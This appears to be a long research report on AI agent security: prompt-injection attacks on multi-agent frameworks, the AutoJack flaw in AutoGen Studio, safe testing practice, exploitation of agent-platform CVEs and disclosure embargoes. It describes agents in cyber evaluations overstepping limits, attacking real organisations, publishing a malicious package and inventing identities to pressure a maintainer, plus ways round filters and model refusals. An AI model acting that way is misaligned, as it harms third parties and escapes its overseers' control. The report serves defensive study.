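The paper appears to have swapped its AutoGen averages for web pages and local files. It gives 58%, 64% and 58% for web pages and the higher set for local files, but its results for each model imply the opposite. The paper's headline range for web pages, 45% to 64% across AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, therefore probably understates how well the web attack worked against AutoGen.

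The choice of design made little difference. Round Robin has no orchestrator for an attacker to redirect, but it did no better than the others, so a fixed order of steps is little defence when one of those steps runs code. In AI-Q, the read-only tools probably limited the damage more than the fixed order did.

The choice of model made a large difference, but which model was safer depended on the attack. In Magentic-One, GPT-4o was far more vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini to a hostile file but less vulnerable to a hostile web page.

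Attack success rates can also be low because a model isn't capable enough to complete the attack. In the tests on CrewAI, a more capable orchestrator generally made it easier to steal data, and Triedman and colleagues suggest that better models complete long attacks more reliably. Gemini 1.5 Flash may have been safer partly because it lost track of the task, in which case upgrading the model could make the same team of agents more dangerous. All four models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

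Two simpler variants show how hard the attack would be to filter. When the page itself contained both the false error and the program, the attack succeeded in about 20% of AutoGen runs. A screenshot of the redirecting page succeeded in roughly 30%, and a filter that scans only a page's text would miss it because the screenshot contains no searchable text.

The paper says little about disclosure. Its ethics statement says that the work's sole purpose is to illustrate risks in these designs and discourage their broad deployment until the risks are addressed, and that the researchers attacked no live services. The statement does not mention telling Microsoft or the other developers before publication, and the paper's appendix contains the false error messages. The researchers may have thought there was no particular bug to report, since they blame the way agents trust one another's messages.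 Even so, advance notice would have given Microsoft time to change a default, for example by requiring a person's approval before a team of agents runs a downloaded file.

### AutoJack: a flaw in some copies of AutoGen Studio

AutoGen Studio is a visual interface for assembling and trying out AutoGen agents. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) disclosed that a web page could use a browsing agent to run programs on the computer where AutoGen Studio was installed. Microsoft's security researchers found the flaw and named the attack AutoJack. Once the agent opened the page, ordinary code on it could launch the programs, whereas the AutoGen attacks described above relied on hostile text to get a language model to run something.

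AutoGen Studio runs a service on the developer's machine that starts MCP servers. The service had three weaknesses:

- It accepted connections if they carried a label saying that they came from the same machine. This check stops a malicious website open in a person's ordinary browser, but Microsoft says a browser controlled by a local agent could pass it.
- The program's sign-in check skipped this service, because its designers expected the service to check users itself. It never did, so switching on sign-in for AutoGen Studio left the service open.
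- The service took a command from the connection request and ran it, without a list of permitted programs.

To demonstrate the attack, the researchers built a small agent that summarises web pages and gave it the address of a malicious page. Within seconds, AutoGen Studio opened the Windows calculator on the developer's desktop. An attacker could have run a harmful program with the same permissions.

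Microsoft's explanation of the first weakness is incomplete. A browser normally labels such a connection with the website that the page came from, whether a person or an agent controls the browser, so a page from a remote site should fail the check. Microsoft ran its demonstration on a single workstation, where a hostile page's connection might have carried a local label only because the test server was local too. The check is weak in any case, because an agent that can run code could set any label, but it is less clear that a remote page alone would have passed it.

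The third weakness involves the same default that OX Security objected to in Anthropic's kits. Microsoft fixed it in the application, where Anthropic says such checks belong. The weakness also shows that even a Microsoft team that should have known better passed a stranger's command to the kit.

The fix stores the command on the server under a single-use session number and refuses connections with an unknown number. The service also now goes through the normal sign-in check, which does nothing if the developer has left sign-in off. Microsoft advises developers to permit only certain programs as MCP servers, but does not list such a restriction among its own changes.

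Microsoft said that the vulnerable service "was never included in a Python Package Index (PyPI) release", referring to the public registry from which most people install Python software. It had downloaded the current stable version, 0.4.2.2, searched all 55 Python files and not found the service. The Hacker News (2026) then checked other versions and found the flaw in two pre-releases on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. A normal installation does not fetch pre-releases, so the flaw affected only people who had asked for one. But Microsoft had told these people, who were probably the keenest to try new features, that they were safe.

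When The Hacker News published its article, both pre-releases were still available and PyPI had no corrected version. The fix existed only in the source code on GitHub, from commit b047730 onwards. Microsoft's disclosure includes no CVE identifier, and the company reported no attacks outside its own research.

### How to study a private copy

Both pieces of research produced useful results without touching a stranger's system, and their methods, along with their mistakes, suggest some working rules.

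The first is to pin the exact version under test and record it. A researcher could have taken over the machine when testing AutoGen Studio 0.4.3.dev1 but would have found nothing in 0.4.2.2. A version number may not be enough, as NemoClaw's disputed fix showed, so the record should include the commit. It should also name the model, since the same Magentic-One code gave results from 3% to 97% with different models.

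Researchers also need to choose test settings carefully. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-source agents that carry out security attacks, under conditions that favoured the defender. They kept the default configuration but switched on any optional sandbox or guardrail, and they assumed that the operator had changed default passwords and that each job had a clean working environment. A successful attack is therefore hard to blame on careless installation. A blueprint researcher should test the untouched defaults as well, because many deployers will never change them.

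The copy should run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, under an account with few permissions. Microsoft advises users to run browsing agents and AutoGen Studio on separate machines, but doing so would remove the conditions that AutoJack needs, so the parts of the blueprint have to stay together, with a barrier around all of them. The researcher can install everything first and then block network access. If the agent depends on a hosted model, the barrier can allow connections only to that model's provider.

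Tests should use only invented accounts and data. If each false record contains a unique string, a search of the outgoing traffic shows which record leaked. A made-up company may share its name with a real one. Internet standards reserve domain endings such as ".example" and ".test" so that invented addresses don't belong to anyone real, and Microsoft used one of these endings for the attacker's website in its write-up.

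Testers should replace tools that can do harm with safe substitutes. Triedman and colleagues altered the code-running agent so that, when it was about to run the attacker's program, it wrote a unique string to a file and stopped. This recorded that the agents had decided to run the program, without running it. Other tools need more elaborate substitutes. For *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated services, including versions of Gmail, Slack and PayPal, which a tester can reset to the same starting point before every attack. They report spending over 16,000 expert hours on the platform and its tests, but someone studying one blueprint may need only a fake mailbox and a fake payment page.

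A log should record every action, and the agent should not be able to alter it. The agent's final answer is a poor substitute for this log. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with two common kits, from OpenAI and Google, often carried out a harmful action and then replied with a refusal, so a tester who read only the reply would count the attack as a failure. Their platform instead checks what has changed in the simulated service, such as whether money has moved. Automated log reading also needs checking, since Triedman and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini missed far too many successful attacks when they used it for this task.

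A researcher should never probe a stranger's installation to see whether it has the same flaw. OX Security's live test on Letta, for example, was avoidable because Letta could have run it on its own test system.

### Why isolation needs checking

Researchers who intend to follow all these rules can still attack a stranger's systems if the isolation they rely on is missing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. The models were working on capture-the-flag challenges, in which they attack a fictional network to find hidden information. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines could reach the internet.

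In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated company, it found the real one and attacked it in four runs. It obtained passwords and other credentials, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

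In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in the fictional environment for employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on the real PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

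The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access. This did not block any connections, and it probably made matters worse, because the models took it as evidence that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Before each series of runs, a researcher should test the barrier itself by trying, from inside the machine, to open an outside website, look up a domain name and upload something to a package registry. All of these attempts should fail.

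Reading a sample of the results afterwards is a poor replacement. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six had led to a break-in. Someone who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026, and Anthropic discovered them in late July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

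The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

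In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says harm was sometimes narrowly avoided. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, coincidences of naming led the agent there. One project's name contained a keyword from the test, and another developer's email address shared a term with the simulated network.

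AISI noticed when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. It stopped all the runs within about an hour, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier. AISI now plans to monitor tests as they run and to require a reason for any internet access. In most work on blueprints, researchers can avoid the problem by downloading the tools beforehand.

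These tests used very capable models that had some of their usual safeguards switched off and were instructed to attack. Someone who asks a copied research assistant to summarise a hostile page runs a smaller but not negligible risk. In one AutoGen experiment, the researchers asked a team of agents to describe a harmless file. The team did so, then explored the folder unprompted, found one of the attack files stored there and ran it.

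### What a private result says about live systems

How well a result from a private copy applies to a live system depends largely on how much the attack relies on the model's behavior. AutoJack hardly relies on it, because once the agent has opened the page, the outcome depends on code that is the same in every copy of the affected version. Anyone else running that version of AutoGen Studio with a local browsing agent and no additional barrier should get much the same result, whichever model the agent uses. The false error message relies on the model at almost every step, so a deployer who has replaced GPT-4o with another model has in effect a different system.

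DTap offers more recent evidence on attacks of this second kind. Chen and colleagues built an automated attacker that tries different texts in different places and learns from each failure. They used it to tune attacks against one stand-in agent, or surrogate, and people then reviewed the results. The researchers ran the benchmark's 3,876 attack tasks against agents built with several frameworks and models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

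Many of the attacks carried over. When the hostile text came from a third party, attacks succeeded most often against agents built with Google's kit, at 55.7%. When the user was the attacker, the highest success rate was 59.6%, against OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Code resisted best, but about a quarter of the attacks still worked on it. A deployer therefore cannot assume that an attack is harmless just because it was developed on another model.

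The rates do not show how much less effective an attack becomes when used on a new agent. Measuring that would require comparing each agent with the surrogate on the same tasks. Tuning also kept what worked on the surrogate, so an agent that resembles it may look unusually weak. But a real attacker could tune the text again for the new target and do better than these figures suggest.

How the agents compared also depended on the type of attack. OpenClaw was much more resistant than the OpenAI and Google kits to hostile text in tool descriptions. Most agents were easier to fool through a tool or a skill (a stored set of instructions for a task) than through the emails and documents they read, and easier to fool in email and messaging services than in payment and shopping services. A deployer who tests only with poisoned web pages could therefore underestimate the risk from a poisoned tool.

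Permissions and filters can change the result even with the same model. The false error message could still mislead Magentic-One without its code-running agent, but the system would have no obvious way to act on it. A live system may also require a person to approve each program, or block connections to unknown servers. A private copy with default settings lacks these safeguards, so tests on it may overstate the risk to a careful deployer. They may also understate the risk to a deployer who has connected the agent to the company's email, which gives an attacker another way in and more to steal.

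Pasquini and colleagues' study of security agents shows how the two kinds of flaw combine. The attacker controls the system the agent is testing and plants material there that leads the agent to run the attacker's code. The researchers used misleading context instead of explicit instructions, and report that this worked almost every time, even with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Whether the misleading context works depends on the model, and a future model might resist it.

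In 10 of the 12 tools, the attacker could go on to take over the operator's own computer. Three had no sandbox, and in most of the others weak separation between components let the attacker escape it. These are ordinary design faults, so they should exist in any deployment that keeps the same structure, and a better model would not fix them. The researchers recommend designing each tool as if its language model were already hostile. A deployer who does this has less need to know whether a particular payload transfers.

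The study's assumption about human oversight is less well supported. The paper states that none of the 12 tools prompts a person to approve actions, but its own comparison lists an optional approval step for one, RedAmon. If that step works, the result for RedAmon may not apply when an operator uses the step.

A private test in which every attack fails can still miss a real risk. None of the 60 hostile files worked against Round Robin with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but if the runs were independent, a true success rate of almost 5% could produce that result by chance. The same agents ran the attacker's program in 60% of the web tests. To know their own risk, deployers have to repeat the test on a private copy of their system, with its actual model, permissions and filters, and test again whenever one of these changes.

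## PraisonAI, Langflow, Flowise and Ruflo: what followed disclosure

PraisonAI, Langflow, Flowise and Ruflo are open-source platforms for building and running AI agents. Most people install them directly, so fixes should reach users more easily than fixes to a blueprint reach copies of it. Even so, someone was probing or attacking two of the four within days of a flaw being published.

| Platform and flaw | Reported to the developers | Fixed | Made public | First hostile activity on record |
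|---|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI, CVE-2026-44338 | By 5 May 2026 | By 12 May, in version 4.6.34 | 8 May (CVE record) and 11 May (advisory) | 11 May: a scan that confirmed the flaw |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Date not given | Date not given | 17 March 2026 | 18 March: attempts, then theft of data from decoys |
| Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | Date not given | September 2025, in version 3.0.6 | September 2025 | April 2026: attempts from one address |
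| Ruflo, CVE-2026-59726 | 30 June 2026 | Within 24 hours, in version 3.16.3 | In the release notes for the fix | None reported |

### PraisonAI: a scan, but no break-in

PraisonAI coordinates several agents on one task. It came with an older server program that had sign-in disabled in its code, so anyone who could connect could list the agents and start whatever workflow the operator had configured. A sample deployment file also made the server accept connections from any network, with no warning to the operator.

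*CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) reports activity recorded by sensors that the security company Sysdig runs. GitHub published the advisory at 13:56 UTC on 11 May. That afternoon, one rented cloud machine sent about 140 requests in two short bursts, first trying paths common to many kinds of software and then paths typical of AI agents. At 17:40, 3 hours 44 minutes after the advisory, it requested the list of agents without signing in.

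The scanner never tried to start a workflow. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Targeted PraisonAI Vulnerability Hours After Disclosure* reports "exploitation attempts", while The Hacker News calls the activity consistent with an initial check. The second description fits the data better, because the scanner used the flaw only to confirm that it was there. It identified itself as "CVE-Detector", a name that a criminal or a company measuring exposure might equally choose.

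The figure of 3 hours 44 minutes also depends on the starting point. According to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, the CVE record appeared on 8 May at 13:35 UTC. It named both exposed functions, and CISA noted the same day that a proof of concept existed and that attackers could automate the attack. The first probe came about 76 hours after that record appeared. That is still fast, but it does not support Clark's conclusion that deployers of such software have only "single-digit hours".

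Deployers may have had less time than either count suggests. Clark says the newest package was still 4.6.33 when the advisory came out, although the CVE record already listed 4.6.34 as the fixed version. If both are right, people could read about the fix before they could install it in the usual way.

The GCVE page also reproduces an entry from KEVIntel, another tracking service, that lists "successful exploitation" with 70% confidence. The entry cites a public report as evidence and describes no separate incident, so it may rest on the same scan. Real misuse would be hard to find afterwards because, as Clark points out, unauthorised requests look the same as normal ones in the application's logs. He advises operators to check their bills from AI providers, since an attacker could run the workflow repeatedly at the operator's expense.

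### Langflow: real theft from decoy systems

In Langflow, users build an agent by connecting components on a screen. One function let visitors without an account run workflows that the owner had made public. It also executed Python code that visitors sent, so a stranger could take control of the program with a single request.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) presents the best evidence from any of the four cases. Within hours of the advisory, the company set up honeypots, decoy systems that run vulnerable software and record what attackers do to it. The first attempt came at 16:04 UTC on 18 March, just under 20 hours after the advisory. Over 48 hours, the decoys recorded attacks from six addresses.

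Four of the addresses sent identical code, which ran a harmless command and reported the result to an outside server. The other two listed files, tried to install a second program, and copied credentials from environment variables and configuration files. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) distinguishes the first attempt from the first theft of data, which came shortly before the 25-hour mark. Sysdig thinks the four scanning addresses probably shared one operator, as did the other two, so there may have been only two attackers.

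These break-ins succeeded, but the machines were decoys that Sysdig had set up. Sysdig doesn't identify any company whose live system was breached, though the article's title, which says that attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours", could easily be read that way. The break-ins do show that the attack worked from start to finish and that at least one attacker wanted credentials. The first attempt may have come earlier than 20 hours, since someone could have attacked a real system before the decoys were running.

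Sysdig also concludes that the attackers built their exploits from the text of the advisory, because there was no public demonstration on GitHub at the time. This is plausible, since the advisory named the vulnerable function and explained how code got into it. But the attackers may also have had a private demonstration or studied the code itself, and Sysdig could not tell from its decoys which of these happened.

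### Flowise: nearly seven months of apparent quiet

Flowise is another visual agent builder. One component let users enter settings for an MCP server and executed the text as JavaScript without checking it. SonicWall's *FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution (CVE-2025-59528)* credits Kim SooHyun with discovering the flaw. The Hacker News reports that Flowise released a fix and an advisory in September 2025.

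In April 2026 the security company VulnCheck announced that its sensors had begun to detect use of the flaw. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* quotes VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon, who said the activity came from a single address on the Starlink satellite network and that 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise instances were exposed online. Her figure counts instances that outsiders could find, whether or not they still ran an old version. SecurityWeek describes the activity as attempts, and none of these accounts identifies an organisation that was breached.

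Attackers may really have ignored the flaw for seven months. One possible reason is that, according to Flowise, an attack requires an API token, a secret key that identifies a permitted user. SonicWall says no sign-in is necessary. The CVSS score of 10 is also based on no sign-in being needed, because a flaw that requires an account cannot get the maximum. If Flowise is right, the score overstates how easily a stranger could exploit the flaw.

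It is just as possible that attacks began before April 2026, when VulnCheck first saw the flaw in use, and that its sensors missed them. An operator who had updated in the autumn was safe either way, but the gap does not show that those who waited were safe too.

### Ruflo: a one-day repair

Ruflo coordinates groups of coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Its sample deployment file exposed 233 tools, with no sign-in required, on every network the machine belonged to. One tool could run commands, so anyone able to reach the machine could take control of Ruflo's container, read the operator's keys for AI services, and plant false entries in the agents' long-term memory.

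Noma Security reported the flaw on 30 June 2026, and the maintainer, Reuven Cohen, released a fix within 24 hours, according to The Hacker News. The fixed version accepts connections only from the same machine by default, restricts the command tool, and turns on sign-in for the database that stores conversations.

The Hacker News reports no attacks on Ruflo before or after the fix, but it cites no sensor data that could have revealed any. The quick repair does not show whether anyone exploited the flaw before Cohen found it. Because of this uncertainty, the advice to operators of exposed systems is to update, replace their keys, and search the agents' memory for planted entries, which an update would not remove.

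Ruflo's deployment file, like a copied blueprint, can also keep a flaw after the project has fixed it. An operator who adapted the old file for their own network may keep its open connection after installing the new version. The update should still restrict the command tool, but the operator would have to correct the network setting by hand.

### Attacks that nobody logged

The sensors in these cases are a small sample of the systems an attacker might choose. Suppose a company runs 50 decoys (an invented number) among 13,500 exposed Flowise instances, and an attacker picks 100 instances at random. The chance that the attacker picks no decoys, and so goes unseen, is (1 − 50/13,500)¹⁰⁰, or about 69%. An attacker who chose particular companies would be even less likely to meet a decoy, and the sensors would not detect an attack on a system inside a company's own network.

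Publicity, by contrast, can make attacks seem faster and more common than they are, because a company that records an attack within hours has a reason to write about it, while nobody writes about a flaw that goes unattacked. Sysdig cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 CVE identifiers, as showing that the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. That median leaves out flaws that were never exploited, so it shows only how quickly attacks come when they happen. Sysdig recommends that operators who cannot install fixes in time detect attacks as they happen, and it sells software that does this.

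### Madhavapeddy's argument about hints

Clark writes that AI lets attackers work out a flaw from its fix and produce an exploit within minutes. The PraisonAI and Langflow cases are weak evidence for this, because nothing Sysdig recorded shows that the attackers used AI. Exploiting either flaw took only a single request, which a competent person could write without AI.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, argued in August 2026 that AI agents could make it riskier to discuss a fix in public before releasing it, as open-source developers commonly do. The proposed change shows which lines were wrong, and a skilled reader can work back from them to an attack. That used to take a few days, so a release within a week or two was reasonable. If an AI agent can do this in minutes, the fix reveals the flaw while every user is still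 running the old version. An embargo has the same problem, because it keeps the explanation secret but usually cannot hide the code.

*28th August 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account of the incident behind this. About ten minutes after the developers shared a patch, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving requests that tried to exploit the kind of flaw it fixed. The patch appears to be for Cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. The Cohttp flaw let visitors read files outside a site's public folder by using encoded slashes. CIRCL (2026) dates the private report to 11 August, the public code change to 14 August and the release to 20 August. *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* credits the fix partly to avsm, Madhavapeddy's GitHub username.

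Madhavapeddy may be right that someone was watching the repository, but the ten-minute timing could also have been a coincidence. Encoded slashes are an old trick that automated scanners try on websites of all kinds. A count of similar requests in the days before the patch would help show which explanation is right.

His own experiment is more convincing. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as saying that his agents found the exploit when he told them only "roughly what it was about", and that he could have used it well before the public patch. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one vendor's safeguards delayed him only slightly. But this was a single flaw, and because he already knew the answer, he could easily have given a better hint than a stranger would. It would also be useful to know how often an agent finds a real flaw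 after hearing a false rumour. If this is common, the hint adds little, and the larger problem is that agents can find flaws without one.

### How quickly and how cheaply models write exploits

The closest measurement to Madhavapeddy's case comes from Anthropic. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for roughly $2,000 each. The model started from public flaws, as an attacker reading an advisory would. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the cost per exploit does not show how often the model failed.

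OpenAI measured a harder task, in which the model also had to find the flaws. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model searched the Linux kernel in October 2026 and identified 2,300 possible flaws. It reproduced 1,700 of them and produced 948 working exploits, at about $1,279 each. All of the exploits require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. Criminals could not buy access to that model, and the $1,279 is an average over a large run, so exploiting a particular flaw could cost more or less.

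Still, the two results together show a weakness in embargoes that better secrecy cannot fix. If finding a new flaw costs about as much as exploiting a known one, someone else may find the same flaw during the embargo without any leak. This may already have happened with libssh2, a library for encrypted connections. In June 2026 a pseudonymous researcher called bikini published more than 30 exploits for open-source software, which they said they had found by automating their tests with OpenAI's models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* reports that the most serious one targeted a libssh2 flaw that another researcher, Tristan Madani, had already reported through formal channels. An analyst told the magazine that attackers were exploiting the flaw when the maintainers had merged a fix but not yet released it.

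Not every model can do this. Willison's newsletter post *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* quotes a benchmark in which the leading agents exploited a substantial share of real flaws. GPT-5.4 completed 54 tasks, but most other combinations of model and agent completed fewer than 15. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided too early that a flaw was not exploitable. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are better evidence of the differences between models than of what an attacker can do now.

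Browsers and operating systems are also much harder targets than the agent platforms discussed here. Langflow's and Ruflo's flaws required no elaborate exploit, so AI would have saved an attacker little work on either. AI probably helps attackers more by letting one person watch thousands of repositories. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, similarly notes that finding the relevant code change takes minutes and asking a model to explain it takes seconds, so an attacker can try this with little effort. A small agent project that nobody would once have studied may now get as much attention as a famous one.

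### Broken embargoes and the maintainers' replies

The Linux developers' usual practice depends heavily on attackers not noticing a fix. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes how Hyunwoo Kim followed it in spring 2026 when he found that the repair for a flaw called Copy Fail was incomplete. He explained the danger to a closed list of engineers and published the code change without comment. According to *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026), an outsider recognised what the change was for, wrote an exploit and published it on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. Jericho credits a public link to the change and the outsider's own analysis. This is good evidence that a quiet fix can reveal a flaw, but not that AI was needed to find it.

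Other embargoes failed because people leaked details. Wiz reported serious flaws in the web language PHP on 24 August 2026, and the developers planned to release fixes on 21 October, but details leaked a day early (Willison, 2026). According to Hackaday, Akamai, which protects websites from attack, later complained about the rush to confirm and reproduce the flaw. It said that one researcher had published a reconstruction before the patch existed, and that attempted attacks began before most administrators knew there was anything to fix. Hackaday also reports that a leak in November forced the disclosure of a flaw in Java, though the developers released fixes the same afternoon.

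Akamai wants companies to keep using embargoes and respect them better. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, instead considers any bug found with AI to be public already, as Hackaday reported in May, and he asks people who report one to verify it and help fix it. His position makes sense if other people with the same tools are likely to find the same bug, but it makes less sense when finding the bug required an unreleased model or a lot of money.

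Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, replied to Madhavapeddy with figures from his own project. Rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters contained something worth examining, so he could not ignore them. GitHub used to assign a CVE identifier in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, and he has had to release fixes without one. Willison presents this as confirmation of Madhavapeddy's argument, but Craig-Wood is describing an excess of reports, which is a different part of the problem from attackers exploiting a patch within minutes.

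The two problems make each other worse. Maintainers need to release faster, according to the summary of Madhavapeddy's argument in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), but they also have more reports to get through before each release. By June 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws, or about 6%, according to the Atlantic Council. Many of those reports were recent, so the share should rise, but another model might find any flaw that is still unpatched.

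Deployers then add their own delay. According to Sysdig, organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch. The Cohttp fix was public for six days before its release, so a typical organisation would have been exposed for about 26 days after the first public hint of the flaw. A derived deployment would probably take longer to patch.

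## Whom to tell and when: disclosure for code with many copies

The publisher of a blueprint can usually write a fix but can't deliver it to derived deployments, so an embargo protects users less than usual. Most users of a finished product can protect themselves when the embargo ends by accepting an update, whereas deployers of a blueprint are only starting to find out whether their copy has the flaw and how to merge the fix into code they have changed. The embargo still gives the publisher time to write a good fix, but extending it from 30 to 90 days would leave most copies just as exposed on the day of publication.

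### How long flaws survive in copies

People copied flawed sample code long before agent blueprints existed. Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, studied tutorials for PHP, a language for building websites. They ran six Google searches a beginner might make, read the top five results for each, and found that 9 of the 30 tutorials contained a security flaw. They then looked for the same flaws in 64,415 public PHP projects.

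The researchers turned each flawed passage into a template that kept the code's structure and data flow but allowed any names and text, because a plain text search would have missed copies with renamed variables. The search produced 820 matches. The researchers checked them by hand and found 117 real vulnerabilities, most of them SQL injection.

This is weaker evidence of copying than it first appears, because the researchers could identify only 8 of the 117 as replicas of tutorial code, all from one tutorial and all in little-known projects. The other programmers may have made a common mistake independently. The paper's figures give about 1.9 vulnerabilities per 1,000 projects in the least popular group, 2.2 in the middle group and 0.3 in the most popular, which only partly supports its claim that flawed projects were more common among the least popular. The more important result for disclosure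 is that the researchers ran the whole search on one ordinary computer with a home internet connection. Anyone who learns of a flaw in a blueprint can look for public copies in the same way.

In *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022) studied flaws that remain in copies of code after the original is fixed, which they call orphan vulnerabilities. Their tool starts from the commit that fixed a flaw, lists every earlier version of the affected file, and searches a nearly complete collection of public code for exact copies of those versions.

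One of their four cases was a flaw in libpng, a library for reading images. The library's developers fixed it in August 2017, but more than three years later 63,441 projects still had a vulnerable version of the affected file and only 458 had a version known to be fixed. Another 20,274 had changed the file in some other way. The researchers inspected ten of these, and eight had fixed the flaw. If that small sample is typical, vulnerable copies still outnumbered repaired ones by about four to one.

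Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, had a very different outcome. Seven years after the fix, 3,156 projects had a repaired file and 121 had a vulnerable one. Only eight of the 121 had been active since the fix. Publicity probably helped, but it may not be the only reason. The libpng projects that the researchers examined closely had copied the whole library into other software, where its updates were easy to miss.

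The researchers also picked active, independent projects that still had the libpng flaw and offered a patch to 82 of them. Within two weeks, seven accepted it, one upgraded the library instead, two declined, and 72 did not reply. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic warning service, had not flagged the flaw in any of the projects hosted on GitHub, because it checks the packages a project declares, not the files copied into it.

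A larger study by Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) started from 3,615 known flaws and found 3,044,644 copied vulnerable files in about 719,000 projects. The projects had replaced only 100,889 of the files, or 3.3%, with a fixed version. (The paper's discussion gives 1.3%, which does not match its counts.) Most of these projects were tiny, with a median of seven commits, and a project can contain a vulnerable file without using it in a dangerous way. But even in popular projects, those with at least 100 stars on GitHub, half of the flaws remained for more than three years.

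Contacting people worked better in this study. The researchers wrote to popular projects that had published a security contact. Two-thirds replied, and half had fixed the flaw a month after disclosure. These projects had more time to act than the 82 in the earlier study and were probably better run to begin with, so the contact address does not explain the whole difference. Such contacts are also rare, since only 1.7% of all projects with copied flaws, and 11.6% of the popular ones, had a security policy file.

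*File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) cites a study in which fixes took a median of 27 weeks to reach modified copies of a file. By comparison, organisations take about 20 days to install an ordinary patch, according to Sysdig, though the two figures come from different kinds of software. The paper also cites 207 npm packages that contained vulnerable copies of other packages, none of which npm's own security check could detect.

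All these studies covered public code, so they missed companies that copy a blueprint into a private repository. Those companies may repair it more quickly or more slowly than public projects do.

### What the disclosure rules cover

The CVE Program's catalogue can include flaws in abandoned software. A record can carry a label showing that the vendor no longer supported the product when the identifier was assigned. Anthropic's decision not to patch its archived SQLite server therefore did not rule out a CVE identifier for the flaw. A vendor with the authority to assign identifiers normally gets the first chance to do so, but a finder whom the vendor turns away can ask another numbering body.

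The program normally assigns one identifier to a flaw in shared code, however many products contain that code. A deployment that inherits a faulty function from a blueprint would come under the blueprint's identifier. Two companies that independently make the same mistake while building from Cisco's Foundry specification would need separate identifiers. A shared identifier is convenient for people, but a scanner that matches product names will still miss a renamed copy.

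Several organisations help when a flaw affects many parties. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University contacts vendors on a finder's behalf. By default it publishes the flaw 45 days after its first attempt to reach them, even if no patch exists, so a vendor cannot keep a flaw secret by not replying. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has guidelines for disclosures that involve several vendors, including suppliers further up and down the chain. Both approaches work best when somebody can name the affected parties. For a blueprint, the known parties may include IBM or AWS Labs, which publish their own versions, but not a hospital or law firm that copied the code.

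The newest guidance comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, two industry bodies. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) advise finders to give the project a private demonstration of the flaw, a proposed patch and a test that would catch the flaw if it came back. They estimate that a developer needs one to eight hours to assess each report, so a patch saves overworked maintainers time. They also warn that someone else may have already found the same flaw.

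This is good advice for blueprints, and the test is especially useful because deployers can run it on their own copies. The guidance on timing is less helpful. It recommends keeping the demonstration private until fixes are public, but a blueprint's fix can be public for years while most copies stay vulnerable.

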